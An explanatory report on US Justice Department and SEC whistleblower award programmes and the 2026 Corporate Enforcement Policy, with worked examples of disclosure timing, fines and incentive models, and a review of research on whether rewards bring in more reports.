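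Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the SEC must pay a qualifying whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected in a case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC chooses the percentage within that range, and the total award has no cap. A whistleblower can appeal to a federal court if the SEC denies her an award, but she can't contest a percentage within the range.

| Money collected | Highest award under the pilot | Award under the SEC's percentages |
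|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $3 million | $1 million to $3 million |
| $100 million | $30 million | $10 million to $30 million |
| $300 million | $40 million | $30 million to $90 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $50 million to $150 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $100 million to $300 million |

On recoveries of up to $100 million, the SEC's and the department's programmes have the same maximum award but different minimums. The SEC must pay a qualifying whistleblower at least 10% of the money recovered, while the department doesn't have to pay her anything. On recoveries above $500 million, the SEC's minimum exceeds the most the department's pilot can pay.

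The table also makes the pilot look more generous than it is compared with the SEC's program, because the SEC counts penalties as well as recovered profits, while the department counts only forfeiture. If a bribery case produced a $200 million criminal fine and a $40 million forfeiture, the pilot would pay at most $12 million. The SEC's percentages, applied to the whole $240 million, would give between $24 million and $72 million.

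The SEC is also more willing to pay people who took part in the misconduct. It excludes those convicted of a related crime and can reduce an award because of the whistleblower's own guilt, but it has no general bar on meaningful participants. This makes its programme more useful for uncovering schemes that only the participants know about, though it also means the SEC sometimes rewards a wrongdoer.

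### Rewards for reporting cartels

The department's Antitrust Division has had its own rewards programme since July 2025. It pays for information about antitrust crimes, such as price fixing and bid rigging, that affect the U.S. Postal Service. The Postal Service helps run the programme and supplies the legal authority for the payments. A whistleblower can receive between 15% and 30% of a criminal fine of at least $1 million.

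In January 2026, about six months after its launch, the antitrust programme made its first payment, $1 million to a whistleblower in the case of EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used cars. The older awards pilot still had no claim forms then. The antitrust programme was probably faster partly because it bases its awards on fines, which avoids the slower process of forfeiting assets and settling other people's claims to them. But it covers far fewer crimes, and even a cartel falls outside it if the Postal Service was not affected.

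### Payment when prosecutors file charges

On 20 October 2026 the department's new National Fraud Enforcement Division announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP), whose awards don't depend on forfeiture. It pays between $10,000 and $30,000 for a tip that leads to criminal charges. *Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud* (2026) argues that whistleblowers need more certainty about how much they will receive and when.

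WHIP followed Directive 26-12, which Colin McDonald, the head of the division, issued on 1 October. The directive set four priorities for corporate cases, which National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* summarises as health care, government contracting, revenue evasion, and offences involving tariffs, imports or forced labour. The directive requires prosecutors to give "great weight" to factors such as management's involvement, concealment, conduct lasting three years or more, and losses of at least $25 million. McDonald also told his staff to design incentives for whistleblowers, including people who had taken part in the crime.

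WHIP covers a narrower range of crimes than his priorities do. According to the Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) page, eligible tips concern health care fraud or fraud on programmes run by seven federal departments and the Small Business Administration. The division is particularly interested in hospices, home health care, day care and special services. Tipsters need not show a minimum loss, and a failed fraud can count.

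The division pays only after prosecutors have filed charges and made them public, so a tipster has to wait while charges are under seal, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026). Several people can receive rewards in the same case. A tipster who receives $30,000 can still claim a larger award under another programme, such as a share of a forfeiture. The Treasury has committed $25 million to WHIP for an initial three years, which would pay for about 830 tips at the top rate or 2,500 at the bottom if all of it went on rewards.

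The exclusions resemble those of the awards pilot. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) notes that WHIP is narrower than McDonald's directive in that it generally excludes people who meaningfully participated in the misconduct. The department also retains sole discretion over whether to pay, so WHIP makes the size and date of a reward more predictable but does not guarantee one.

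The law firm Benesch objects in *Cash At Indictment* (2026) that the government will be paying for accusations no court has tested. A grand jury, the panel that approves an indictment, hears only the prosecution's side. This is a real weakness, since a tipster could keep a reward even if the case later failed. But prosecutors decide whether the evidence justifies charges. A flat payment before trial also gives the tipster less reason to exaggerate in court than a share of the eventual forfeiture would, although the chance of a larger award later leaves some of that incentive.

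Baker (2026), in *The Joker's Wild*, predicts that WHIP will be less effective and less transparent than existing programmes. WHIP is too new for anyone to test its effectiveness, but the size of the payments gives some reason to doubt it. A payment of $30,000 would not compensate most professionals for losing a job, though a hospice aide who sees false bills might find it worth having.

### Non-prosecution offers for the guilty

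An employee who played a substantial part in the crime generally can't collect an award from the department. He can still offer to testify in exchange for lighter treatment, but traditionally that often meant pleading guilty and asking the judge for a shorter sentence, which left him with a conviction.

In January 2024 federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York (SDNY), which covers Wall Street, announced a pilot that offered some of these people non-prosecution agreements instead. The Criminal Division started a similar programme in April 2024. To qualify, participants must report misconduct that prosecutors don't already know about, tell the whole truth and help prosecutors pursue the others involved. The Criminal Division also requires them to give up their profits from the crime. Both programmes exclude chief executives and chief financial officers, and the Criminal Division's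 also excludes anyone who organised or led the scheme.

If the department finds a whistleblower too culpable for an award, it considers whether he qualifies for a non-prosecution agreement under the Criminal Division's offer, and he doesn't have to apply separately. A minor participant can receive both an award and an agreement.

A vice-president might devise a bribery scheme that a sales manager carries out for a bonus and an accounts clerk conceals on orders. If the clerk reports first, she may get an award and an agreement that protects her from prosecution. The sales manager may get the agreement if he reports first, but no money. The vice-president can expect neither under these programmes, although he can still negotiate with prosecutors in the ordinary way. The offers set employees against one another as well as against the company, because information that one of them has already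 given prosecutors is no longer new when another reports it.

The SDNY programme still appears to be running. National Law Review's account of Directive 26-12 lists it, along with a similar programme in the Eastern District of New York, among the department's existing initiatives in October 2026. It is less certain whether the Criminal Division's offer still stands. Neither National Law Review nor the department's current page on the awards pilot mentions it. The department wrote the offer into the pilot's 2024 guidance, and Foley & Lardner found the eligibility rules unchanged in May 2025. A lawyer for the sales manager would need to confirm that the offer stands before letting him confess.

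## What happens if an employee reaches prosecutors before the company does?

The company can still receive a declination (a decision not to prosecute) if the employee also reported the matter internally. It must tell the Justice Department "as soon as reasonably practicable", and no later than 120 days after the internal report. A company that takes longer, or whose employee did not report internally, usually loses that chance. If it reports in good faith anyway, it can expect a settlement, usually on milder terms than it would get if it waited for prosecutors to contact it.

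These terms come from the Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP) of March 2026, which the Criminal Division had developed over ten years. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2016 pilot for foreign bribery cases, which formally set out for the first time what such a company could gain by reporting itself. In January 2023 the division extended the scheme to all its corporate cases, but it offered only a presumption that it would decline to prosecute. It made this a promise in May 2025, and the 2026 policy extended the promise to the whole department.

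### Three levels of leniency

Under Part I of the policy, the department will not prosecute a company that voluntarily disclosed the crime, cooperated fully (which includes naming the people involved), promptly remedied the wrongdoing and has no aggravating circumstances. The company pays no fine, but it must give up its profits from the crime and compensate the victims. The department publishes its decision not to prosecute, which is called a declination.

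Part II covers companies that cooperated and put things right as fully as Part I requires, and missed the declination only because their good-faith report did not count as voluntary or because aggravating circumstances call for a criminal settlement. Prosecutors offer these companies a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) lasting less than three years, without an outside monitor, and take 50% to 75% off the low end of the fine range under the federal Sentencing Guidelines. They may withhold the NPA if the aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or there are several of them.

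Part III covers all other companies, including those that never reported. Prosecutors choose the type of settlement, its length and whether to impose a monitor, and they may take at most 50% off the fine. Under the 2025 text, they had to subtract the discount from the low end of the fine range if the company had fully cooperated and remediated, and otherwise pick a starting point to suit the case. This part stayed largely the same in 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

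Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the four aggravating circumstances: the seriousness of the offence, egregious or pervasive misconduct within the company, severe harm, and a criminal record. The 2026 policy made the criminal-record test stricter. In 2025 an earlier conviction or criminal settlement counted only if it was less than five years old and concerned similar misconduct. Now it counts if it meets either condition. A manufacturer that has just discovered a bribery scheme would have passed this test in 2025 but would fail it today if it had settled a criminal customs case three years ago or a criminal bribery case in 2012.

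Prosecutors may still grant a declination when there are aggravating circumstances. They may weigh the severity of those circumstances against the company's cooperation and remediation, and Paul, Weiss notes that the 2026 text also lets them count the self-disclosure in the company's favour.

General Cable, which settled in 2016, promptly reported its own bribery, cooperated and made extensive reforms, but its misconduct was too serious for it to avoid a penalty. Senior executives had knowingly failed to control payments to middlemen, which led to illegal payments in at least five countries and more than $50 million in profits. Prosecutors gave the company an NPA and a penalty of about $20 million, 50% below the low end of its range. That was the largest discount then available to a company in its position, but it would now be the minimum under Part II.

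### What makes a disclosure voluntary

The U.S. Department of Justice set out five tests in its 2025 text, and the 2026 policy keeps their substance:

- The company told the right office.
- The department did not already know about the misconduct.
- The company had no existing duty to disclose it to the department. (On this wording, a duty to inform some other authority, such as the incident reports that AI labs owe to California, is a separate matter.)
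- No disclosure by others or government investigation was imminent.
- The company reported within a reasonably prompt time after becoming aware of the misconduct, which it has to prove.

The rule on which office a company must report to became less strict in 2026. Previously, a report counted only if the company made it to the Criminal Division or that division took part in the eventual settlement. A company now reports to the appropriate criminal office of the department, and a good-faith report to one office still counts if another takes over the case. A report made only to a regulator or a state still generally does not count, but Andrews and colleagues note that prosecutors may accept such a report if the company made it in good faith and the circumstances justify it, and may treat it as evidence of cooperation even if they don't accept it.

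Health care companies received more specific instructions in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Raises the Stakes*, a company that reports a suspected health care crime to the department's Health Care Fraud Section may now benefit from both the CEP and the health department inspector general's disclosure program. A company that tells only the inspector general generally can't get a declination based on that report.

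There is no fixed deadline for prompt disclosure. In 2023 Andrew Gentin, who then headed the unit responsible for corporate enforcement policy in the Criminal Division's Fraud Section, said that most companies that had disclosed within about six months had qualified as prompt. The chemical company Albemarle did not qualify that year, because it reported about nine months after obtaining evidence of misconduct. It still received 45% off its penalty, partly because it had dismissed 11 employees, withheld bonuses from 16 and stopped using sales agents.

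A company's disclosure can also fail to count as voluntary even if the company did not delay. AAR, which settled a foreign bribery case in December 2024, came forward without knowing that an independent source had already alerted the department. Foreign media had also reported irregularities. Prosecutors therefore did not treat AAR's disclosure as voluntary, and it also received a 45% reduction in its penalty. Under today's Part II, a company in AAR's position could expect a reduction of at least 50% if it had fully cooperated and fixed the problems.

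### The 120-day rule

Until August 2024, if a whistleblower reported internally and only threatened to go to the government, the department regarded discovery as imminent and did not treat the company's later disclosure as voluntary. The awards pilot, which opened that month, would have made such cases much more common, so the Criminal Division added an exception to its leniency policy at the same time.

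Under the exception, a company can still qualify for a declination when an employee reports both internally and to the department, even if the department hears from the employee first. The company must report in time and meet the other requirements. Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Unveils New Guidance On Self-Reporting And Enforcement Priorities* describes this as a 120-day grace period.

The employee is also protected. If she goes to the department within 120 days of reporting internally, it treats her information as if she had provided it on the day of her internal report. Awards go only to people who bring the department something new. Without this rule, she would risk losing her award by giving the company a chance to act, because the company or a colleague might reach prosecutors before her.

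If the employee goes straight to prosecutors, the exception doesn't apply, and the directors may spend weeks debating a disclosure with no reason to know that it can no longer earn a declination. The department's separate awards for reporting cartels have raised the same worry. *The DOJ's Whistleblower Program And Leniency*, published on Mondaq, argues that such large payments will lead employees to avoid internal reporting altogether, and proposes reserving the largest for those who report internally first. The Criminal Division's higher awards for internal reporters are a weaker version of that idea because they remain at prosecutors' discretion.

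The 2026 policy tightened the deadline for companies. Under the 2025 text, a report on day 119 counted the same as a report on day 10. A company must now report "as soon as reasonably practicable", with 120 days as the outer limit. If it reports on day 100, prosecutors can ask why it did not report on day 40. The phrase took effect only in March 2026, so companies have few decisions to guide them.

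In 2025 the Criminal Division promised a declination in ordinary cases, but in cases under the exception it still offered only the older presumption of one. Because it named the exception after the awards pilot, a company can't be certain that the exception covers a tip sent through the newer Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP), or that it will outlast the pilot's three years. The other tests for a voluntary disclosure also still apply, so a company that receives a subpoena on day 50 could have difficulty arguing that no investigation was imminent when it reported on day 60.

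### A worked example

Suppose a hospital equipment maker has earned $15 million by paying bribes to win government contracts abroad, and the low end of its fine range is $40 million.

- **Day 0:** An accountant tells the compliance officer that a foreign consultant has received large fees for no visible work. The compliance officer informs the general counsel the same day. The 120 days begin for the company and for the accountant.
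- **Day 14:** Outside lawyers copy the sales director's messages and begin interviewing his staff.
- **Day 45:** The lawyers find messages in which the director and the consultant agree on the bribes.
- **Day 60:** The accountant has heard nothing and sends the department a tip. For the purposes of an award, her information dates from day 0.
- **Day 90:** In the first version of the story, the company reports to the department.
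- **Day 120:** The company's grace period ends. If the company has still reported nothing, the compliance officer can now claim an award for taking what he knows to prosecutors.
- **Day 130:** In the second version, the company reports only now.

On day 90 the company is inside the limit, but it already had the damaging messages on day 45, so it has to show that it could not reasonably have reported sooner. It might, for instance, have needed the other half of the correspondence from a foreign subsidiary to know whether the director was serious. If prosecutors accept this, and the company cooperates and puts things right, it falls under Part I, surrenders the $15 million and pays no fine. If they don't accept it, the company falls under Part II.

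If the company reports on day 130, it no longer has the exception. The department has already known about the bribes for 70 days, so the disclosure does not meet the requirement to tell prosecutors something new. If the company acted in good faith, it falls under Part II. A company that had waited to see whether anyone would talk might struggle to prove good faith and could fall under Part III.

| Outcome | Reduction | Fine | Other terms |
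|---|---|---|---|
| Part I | No fine to reduce | $0 | Published declination |
| Part II | 50% to 75% off the low end | $10 million to $20 million | Usually an NPA, under three years, no monitor |
| Part III, starting at the low end | 0% to 50% | $20 million to $40 million | Prosecutors decide |
| Part III, starting at the top end | 0% to 50% | $40 million to $80 million | Prosecutors decide |

The last row assumes that the top of the range is twice the low end, as it is for most companies under the Guidelines. All the companies in the table would also have to give up the $15 million.

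Reporting 40 days later cost the company between $10 million and $20 million, but only because the accountant contacted the department. If she had kept quiet, a report on day 130 would have had to meet only the ordinary test of reasonable promptness. The department has generally accepted disclosures made within about six months, so the company would probably still have received its declination. On day 130 the directors don't know whether she has contacted the department.

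The 2026 change to Part II also affects a company that suspects it is too late to reach prosecutors first. Under the 2025 policy, prosecutors had to take 75% off its fine if it still reported, which would have left $10 million in this example. A company that stayed silent would have paid at least $20 million. Now a late reporter could also pay as much as $20 million. In practice it would probably still pay less than a silent company. Andrews and colleagues found that under the 2023 policy, no company that settled a foreign bribery case without a timely, voluntary disclosure received the full 50% reduction then available. With the 45% reduction that Albemarle and AAR received, the silent company would pay $22 million.

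### When reporting is worth the cost

The worked example assumes that the company eventually reports. It could instead dismiss the sales director, stop the payments and tell nobody. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, compares the two courses. Let *D* be what disclosure costs the company, *E* what it costs if prosecutors discover the crime without its help, and *p* the chance that they will. A company that cares only about money discloses if:

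*D* < *p* × *E*

For the equipment maker, suppose the costs in millions of dollars are as follows.

| Cost | The company reports | Prosecutors find out |
|---|---|---|
| Profits surrendered | 15 | 15 |
| Fine | 0 | 20 |
| Lawyers and disruption | 10 | 15 |
| Publicity and lawsuits | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 60 |

The $20 million fine is the best result available under Part III. With these figures, disclosure saves the company money on average only if the chance of discovery is above 50% (30 divided by 60).

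Awards work mainly by changing *p*. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the bribes come to light without any employee's help, through a foreign investigation or a rival's complaint. Five innocent employees also know about the payments. If each of them independently has a 5% chance of telling prosecutors, the overall chance of discovery is:

1 − 0.80 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 38%

Multiplying this by $60 million gives an expected cost of about $23 million for staying silent. Disclosure costs $30 million, so the company keeps quiet. Now suppose that the prospect of an award raises each employee's chance of reporting to 15%:

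1 − 0.80 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 65%

The awards raise the expected cost of silence, and so the most the company would pay to disclose, from $23 million to about $39 million. The company now does better to report, even if no employee ever claims an award. The awards matter more when many innocent people have noticed the crime, because any of them might report it. They would have much less effect on a bribe known only to the director and the consultant, since the pilot generally excludes people who meaningfully participated.

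Graves (2026) announced one of these programmes in 2024 as U.S. attorney for the District of Columbia. In *DOJ Whistleblower Programs*, he similarly argues that together the programmes have fundamentally changed the analysis companies must do before disclosing.

Nobody has good figures for the real value of *p*. According to Mondaq's *The Whistleblower's Dilemma*, the department reported in January 2026 that the awards pilot had received 1,100 submissions since 2024 and that it had referred about half of them to prosecutors. It had referred 80% of the more than 100 tips that arrived after the pilot expanded in May 2025. But a referral doesn't necessarily lead to a charge, and the figures don't include employees who knew about a crime and said nothing.

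Andrews and colleagues write that a company may see less risk if the offence is a technical one outside the administration's priorities, if it is doubtful that American law applies, or if the time limit for charges is close. They add that priorities will probably change under future administrations, so an offence that is not a priority now may become one before the time limit expires.

The Part III discounts also reduce *E*. If prosecutors gave no discount to companies that did not self-report, the fine in the example would be $40 million instead of $20 million, and the cost of discovery would rise to $80 million. Disclosure would then barely make financial sense at a 38% chance of discovery, even without awards. But a company already caught would have no financial reason to help prosecutors identify the individuals responsible. The department accepts less pressure to report early in return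 for that help.

Delay also raises *D*. After day 120, the company may have to pay a Part II fine if the accountant has already contacted the department. If the directors put the chance of that at 40% and expect a fine of $15 million, the average cost of disclosing rises by $6 million, from $30 million to $36 million. This is still below the $39 million cost of silence, but the gap shrinks from $9 million to $3 million.

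The model omits some reasons directors may have for reporting, such as wanting the crime stopped or not wanting to be the people who concealed it. It also treats employees' decisions as independent, although employees influence one another, and it assumes that the company already knows a crime has taken place.

### What haste does to the quality of reports

*Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* (Bantz, November 2026) reported experts' concern that WHIP would add to the pressure on companies to hurry their internal investigations and report before a whistleblower did, which could backfire in some cases.

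A company that reports early risks giving prosecutors an incomplete account. On day 20 the equipment maker might have been able to say only that a consultant had received suspicious fees and that a junior clerk had approved them. A company has to identify the people involved to earn full credit, so it might have named the clerk to prosecutors weeks before its lawyers found the director's messages. It could have corrected its account later, but by then the clerk might already have needed a lawyer.

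The company also risks reporting something that turns out not to be a crime, for example if the consultant did real work but kept poor records. In the model, suppose the lawyers think on day 20 that there is an even chance of bribery, and that a false alarm would cost the company $10 million in legal fees and disruption. Reporting at once would cost $20 million on average, half of $30 million plus half of $10 million. Staying silent would cost about $19 million on average, half of the $39 million it would cost if the bribery were certain. The company would do slightly better to wait until it knew more, but the 2026 wording pushes it to act as soon as it reasonably can.

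Crowell & Moring warns that paying whistleblowers at the charging stage could encourage them to exaggerate and over-report, although people who make frivolous submissions to WHIP risk a permanent ban. A company that fears an exaggerated tip has a further reason to give its own account early.

The department replies that a company need not finish its investigation before reporting, and the 2025 policy let companies supply further facts as they found them. Early disclosure is also the first of the 2026 policy's stated aims, according to Jones Day. *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases* argues that encouraging companies to disclose lets the department pursue culpable individuals quickly and obtain justice for victims. In it, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche assures "well-intentioned businesses" that they will be rewarded throughout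 the department.

The department has tried to make early reporting less risky. Part II protects a company whose good-faith report does not meet the tests. Prosecutors must also try to determine, and tell a company, as soon as practicable whether it qualifies for leniency. Galeotti, who headed the Criminal Division in 2025, said he would "closely scrutinize" any voluntary disclosure that his prosecutors did not recommend for a declination.

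This reasonably addresses the concern about thin reports, because a company that starts with a partial account and keeps adding to it can still earn full credit. It addresses the concern about needless reports less well, because a company that reports a false alarm still pays for the inquiry that follows and cannot withdraw the report.

A faster decision from prosecutors would reduce that cost. On 24 February 2026 federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York (SDNY) announced a programme for financial crimes under which a qualifying company could receive a conditional declination letter within two or three weeks of reporting. The department-wide policy appeared to supersede it two weeks later, and Cleary Gottlieb was unsure whether the office could keep issuing such letters. But in October 2026 National Law Review said the department had applied the SDNY's self-disclosure policy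 in recent matters.

Companies can also save time themselves. Andrews and colleagues advise them to sort internal reports as they arrive and first investigate the few that might lead to a disclosure. They also suggest that directors decide in advance which kinds of case they would be willing to report. The equipment maker's lawyers took two weeks to copy the sales director's messages and another month to find the ones that mattered. If they had copied the messages on day 1, the board might have had its evidence by about day 32, four weeks before the accountant sent her tip.

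## Does this competition bring more wrongdoing to light?

Cash awards probably bring more wrongdoing to light. The best evidence comes from lawsuits over fraud against the US government, where higher rewards led to more suits without any sign that the additional suits were weaker. The effect of leniency for companies is harder to judge, because rules that encourage a company to report a crime can also discourage it from looking for one.

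### Why a company might prefer not to look

Under *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, the law professor Arlen (1994) argued that this rule can discourage companies from watching their staff closely. Auditing accounts or recording traders' calls deters some employees, which lowers the company's expected fines. But it also produces evidence against the employees who aren't deterred, and prosecutors can use that evidence against the company. In the case of Princeton Newport, a securities firm, the government used the firm's own trading records to spot possible illegal trading by an employee, and later drew on its documents and taped phone calls for evidence against the firm itself.

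*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) illustrates the problem with a company that must decide whether to monitor its many employees. In the table, *F* is the company's fine for each crime that comes to light and *M* is the cost of monitoring.

| | No monitoring | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes committed | 5 | 3 |
| Chance that each comes to light | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Crimes that come to light, on average | 1 | 1.5 |
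| Crimes that stay hidden, on average | 4 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost to the company | *F* | 1.5*F* + *M* |

Monitoring is better for the public because it prevents two crimes and leaves far fewer undetected. It is worse for the company, and a higher fine makes it worse still. The numbers are invented, and with some others, monitoring would deter enough crime to be better for the company too. The example also assumes that the company cares only about profit. But it shows why heavier penalties alone may not produce more disclosure.

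### How large the credit has to be

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default fine and a much lower one for companies that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report what they find. The difference between the two fines has to outweigh the added risk of detection that these steps bring.

Suppose that in their example every crime that comes to light at the monitoring company does so through its own report, which earns a discount *d*. Monitoring then pays if:

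1.5 × (1 − *d*) × *F* + *M* < *F*

If monitoring costs a tenth of *F*, the discount has to exceed 40%.

Once the company has found a crime, it must decide whether to report it. Monitoring can no longer prevent that crime, so the company faces the same comparison as the equipment maker's directors. If the chance of discovery is one in four, reporting has to cost less than a quarter of what the company would pay if concealment failed, so a 50% discount would not be enough. A declination is much more likely to persuade the directors.

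Whistleblower awards give a company more reason to report a crime it knows about, but they could either encourage or discourage monitoring. If awards doubled the chance of detection for a company that does not monitor, from 1/5 to 2/5, its five crimes would cost it 2*F*. Monitoring would cost it 1.5*F* plus *M*, so it would do better to monitor, even without a discount, as long as *M* was below half of *F*. But Arlen and Kraakman list cash bounties among the ways a company's own findings reach the government. If awards also raised the chance of detection for a company that monitors from 1/2 to 4/5, its three crimes would cost it 2.4*F*, and it would again do better not to monitor.

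The awards pilot's 120-day wait for compliance and audit staff is a partial remedy, because hiring more of them does not immediately increase the number of people who can report a company's findings for an award.

Arlen and Kraakman add that a company's threat to report its employees deters them only if they believe it. Once a crime has happened, a company that gains nothing from reporting has good reason to stay silent, and employees know it. A rule under which the company loses money by staying silent makes the threat believable, which should deter some crimes.

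In 1997 they judged that the federal Sentencing Guidelines did not give companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report. The present policy offers a much larger reward for reporting, but it departs from their advice on fines. They wanted even a company that had done everything right to pay a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each crime did $10 million of harm and half of such crimes were discovered, the company would pay $20 million for each one discovered, so that over time its fines would equal the total harm. Under a declination, a company gives up its profits from the crime and compensates the victims, but only for the crimes that are discovered.

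Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) take this criticism further. They find that when deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, discounts for self-reporting can increase the harm by making misconduct more profitable still. They also find that managers' pay contracts often undermine penalties aimed at the company or at the managers themselves. These results are theoretical and do not show how often companies behave this way. The department's rules reduce the danger, since a company whose misconduct was egregious or pervasive has no guarantee of a declination. But a company with occasional offences by junior sales staff might well conclude that it can tolerate the risk.

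### Why cartels are different

Arguments for making wrongdoers compete to report first often start with cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. The Antitrust Division's leniency policy, which took its modern form in 1993, lets only the first company to confess escape prosecution, so each member has to worry that another will confess first.

Suppose companies A and B have a cartel. Each would be fined $100 million if the authorities found it, and there is a 10% chance that they will do so unaided. Confessing would cost A $20 million in future cartel profits if B would otherwise have kept quiet. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of being first. A's average costs, in millions of dollars, are:

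| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 10 | 100 |
| A confesses | 20 | 50 |

A stays silent if it trusts B completely, but it does better to confess if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will. B faces the same choice and knows that A does too, so a small suspicion can end the cartel. Without leniency for the first to confess, neither company would have a reason to go to the authorities.

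Cartel members keep quiet because they profit from the crime, but an innocent accountant earns nothing from her employer's bribes. She keeps quiet mainly because she fears for her job, so an award has to make up for what she might lose. Guilty employees are more like cartel members, and offering a non-prosecution agreement to the first of them to come forward follows the same logic.

Only one cartel member can win the race for leniency, but under the 120-day rule a company and its employee can both win. The department gave up some of the pressure to report first so that employees would have a reason to report internally. If the employee goes straight to prosecutors, the situation is closer to that of a cartel.

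An employer can also limit what its staff know, which a cartel member cannot do to its rivals. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Zheng of the University of Texas and Lin Nan of Purdue University. A manager discovers a defect, such as a safety flaw, and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside. Managers share the information when rewards are moderate but may keep it to themselves when rewards are very large, leaving the problem unresolved. The model has not been tested against companies' behaviour, as awards have been in the studies below, but it describes a harm that a count of tips would miss.

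Leniency for cartels also often protects the company's own employees, so a sales manager who fixed prices may want his employer to confess. The Corporate Enforcement Policy gives a guilty employee the opposite incentive, because his employer earns leniency partly by identifying him. If the guilty person sits on the board or advises it, he has a strong reason to argue against disclosure. The threat of an outside report matters most in such a company.

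### Whether rewards bring in more reports

Employees were an important source of information about fraud even before the SEC began paying for tips. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) summarises an earlier study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of 216 corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than any other group. The media revealed 13%, regulators outside the financial markets 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. These figures cover only frauds that became public, so they can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and said nothing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales also traced 17 employee whistleblowers and found that 82% had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

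To find out whether money makes a difference, Dey and colleagues studied 5,138 whistleblower suits filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. A whistleblower who wins such a suit receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. During this period three federal appeals courts made suits more lucrative in their regions:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, limited the government's power to block a settlement in a suit it had not joined.
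- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the whistleblower's original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

The researchers compared the trial courts in each region before and after its ruling, using courts elsewhere to allow for national trends. Because other cases cannot have caused these rulings, this gives better evidence than comparing companies with and without rewards.

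The courts where rewards had risen received 6.9% more suits. The result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so there is a fair possibility that it is due to chance. Adding controls for local conditions reduced the estimate to about 5%, while another statistical method raised it to about 11%. An average court received fewer than three of these suits a year, so a 6.9% increase is roughly one extra suit every five years.

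The additional suits do not seem to have been frivolous. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit in the affected courts, and the shares of suits that it joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%. Some of this may instead be because the 1994 ruling gave the department a new reason to join suits, since it could no longer block a bad settlement from outside. Dey and colleagues checked for such a change in the department's behaviour by looking at suits it had filed without a whistleblower, and found significantly smaller effects.

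By one estimate, the average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, against a long-term fall in annual income of about $6,500. But most suits produced no settlement and therefore no reward, so the average is well above what most whistleblowers received.

The results may not carry over to the awards pilot. The courts in this study raised existing rewards, whereas the pilot offers money where there was often none, which could produce a larger response. But a False Claims Act whistleblower can pursue her own suit if the government declines to join, and the law entitles her to a share if she wins, while an applicant to the pilot depends entirely on the department's discretion. The pilot had probably paid nobody by October 2026, so the effect of its payments could not yet be measured.

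Rewards may also prevent wrongdoing. According to the University of Chicago's Booth business school, research by Lee found that exposure to whistleblowing under state false claims laws reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%. The SEC's programme had a similar effect. The number of detected crimes is therefore a poor measure of success, because a programme that deters fraud leaves less of it to find. Spagnolo and Nyreröd's *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* surveys the evidence on new information, deterrence and administrative costs, and calls it "rather encouraging".

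### Whether employees still report internally

Employers' main objection is that rewards tempt staff to bypass internal channels. Dey and colleagues found no evidence of this. They read the court documents for 1,335 suits brought by 1,666 employees, of whom 897 (53.8%) said they had reported internally before suing. This share did not fall in the courts where rewards rose, and their estimate makes a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely.

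But the documents cover only people who eventually sued. An employee who reported a false invoice and didn't sue because her manager corrected it would not appear in the data. The study therefore can't show whether higher rewards changed the total number of internal reports.

Some internal reports may end up in court because of how employers respond to them. According to the whistleblowers who had reported internally, their employers ignored 60% of the complaints, tried to cover up 10%, opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases and dismissed the whistleblower in 37%. These are one side's allegations, and they come from cases in which internal reporting had failed. In a 2019 version of the research, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely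 to retaliate. Going directly to the government may often be a sensible response to a bad employer. Suits by people who had done this settled more often (30.6%) than suits by people who had reported internally first (24.5%).

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) has the best data on internal reports. It analyses nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, a hotline provider, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the paper found that companies that received more reports faced fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less for them.

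*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) concludes that a large number of internal reports does not necessarily mean more problems, and that it reflects managers' efforts to deal with problems early. This is plausible, but the result is a correlation. A well-run company may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. If so, persuading staff at a badly run company to use the hotline more would not by itself reduce its fines. The study did not test rewards, but it suggests what a company could lose if awards drew reports away from its own system.

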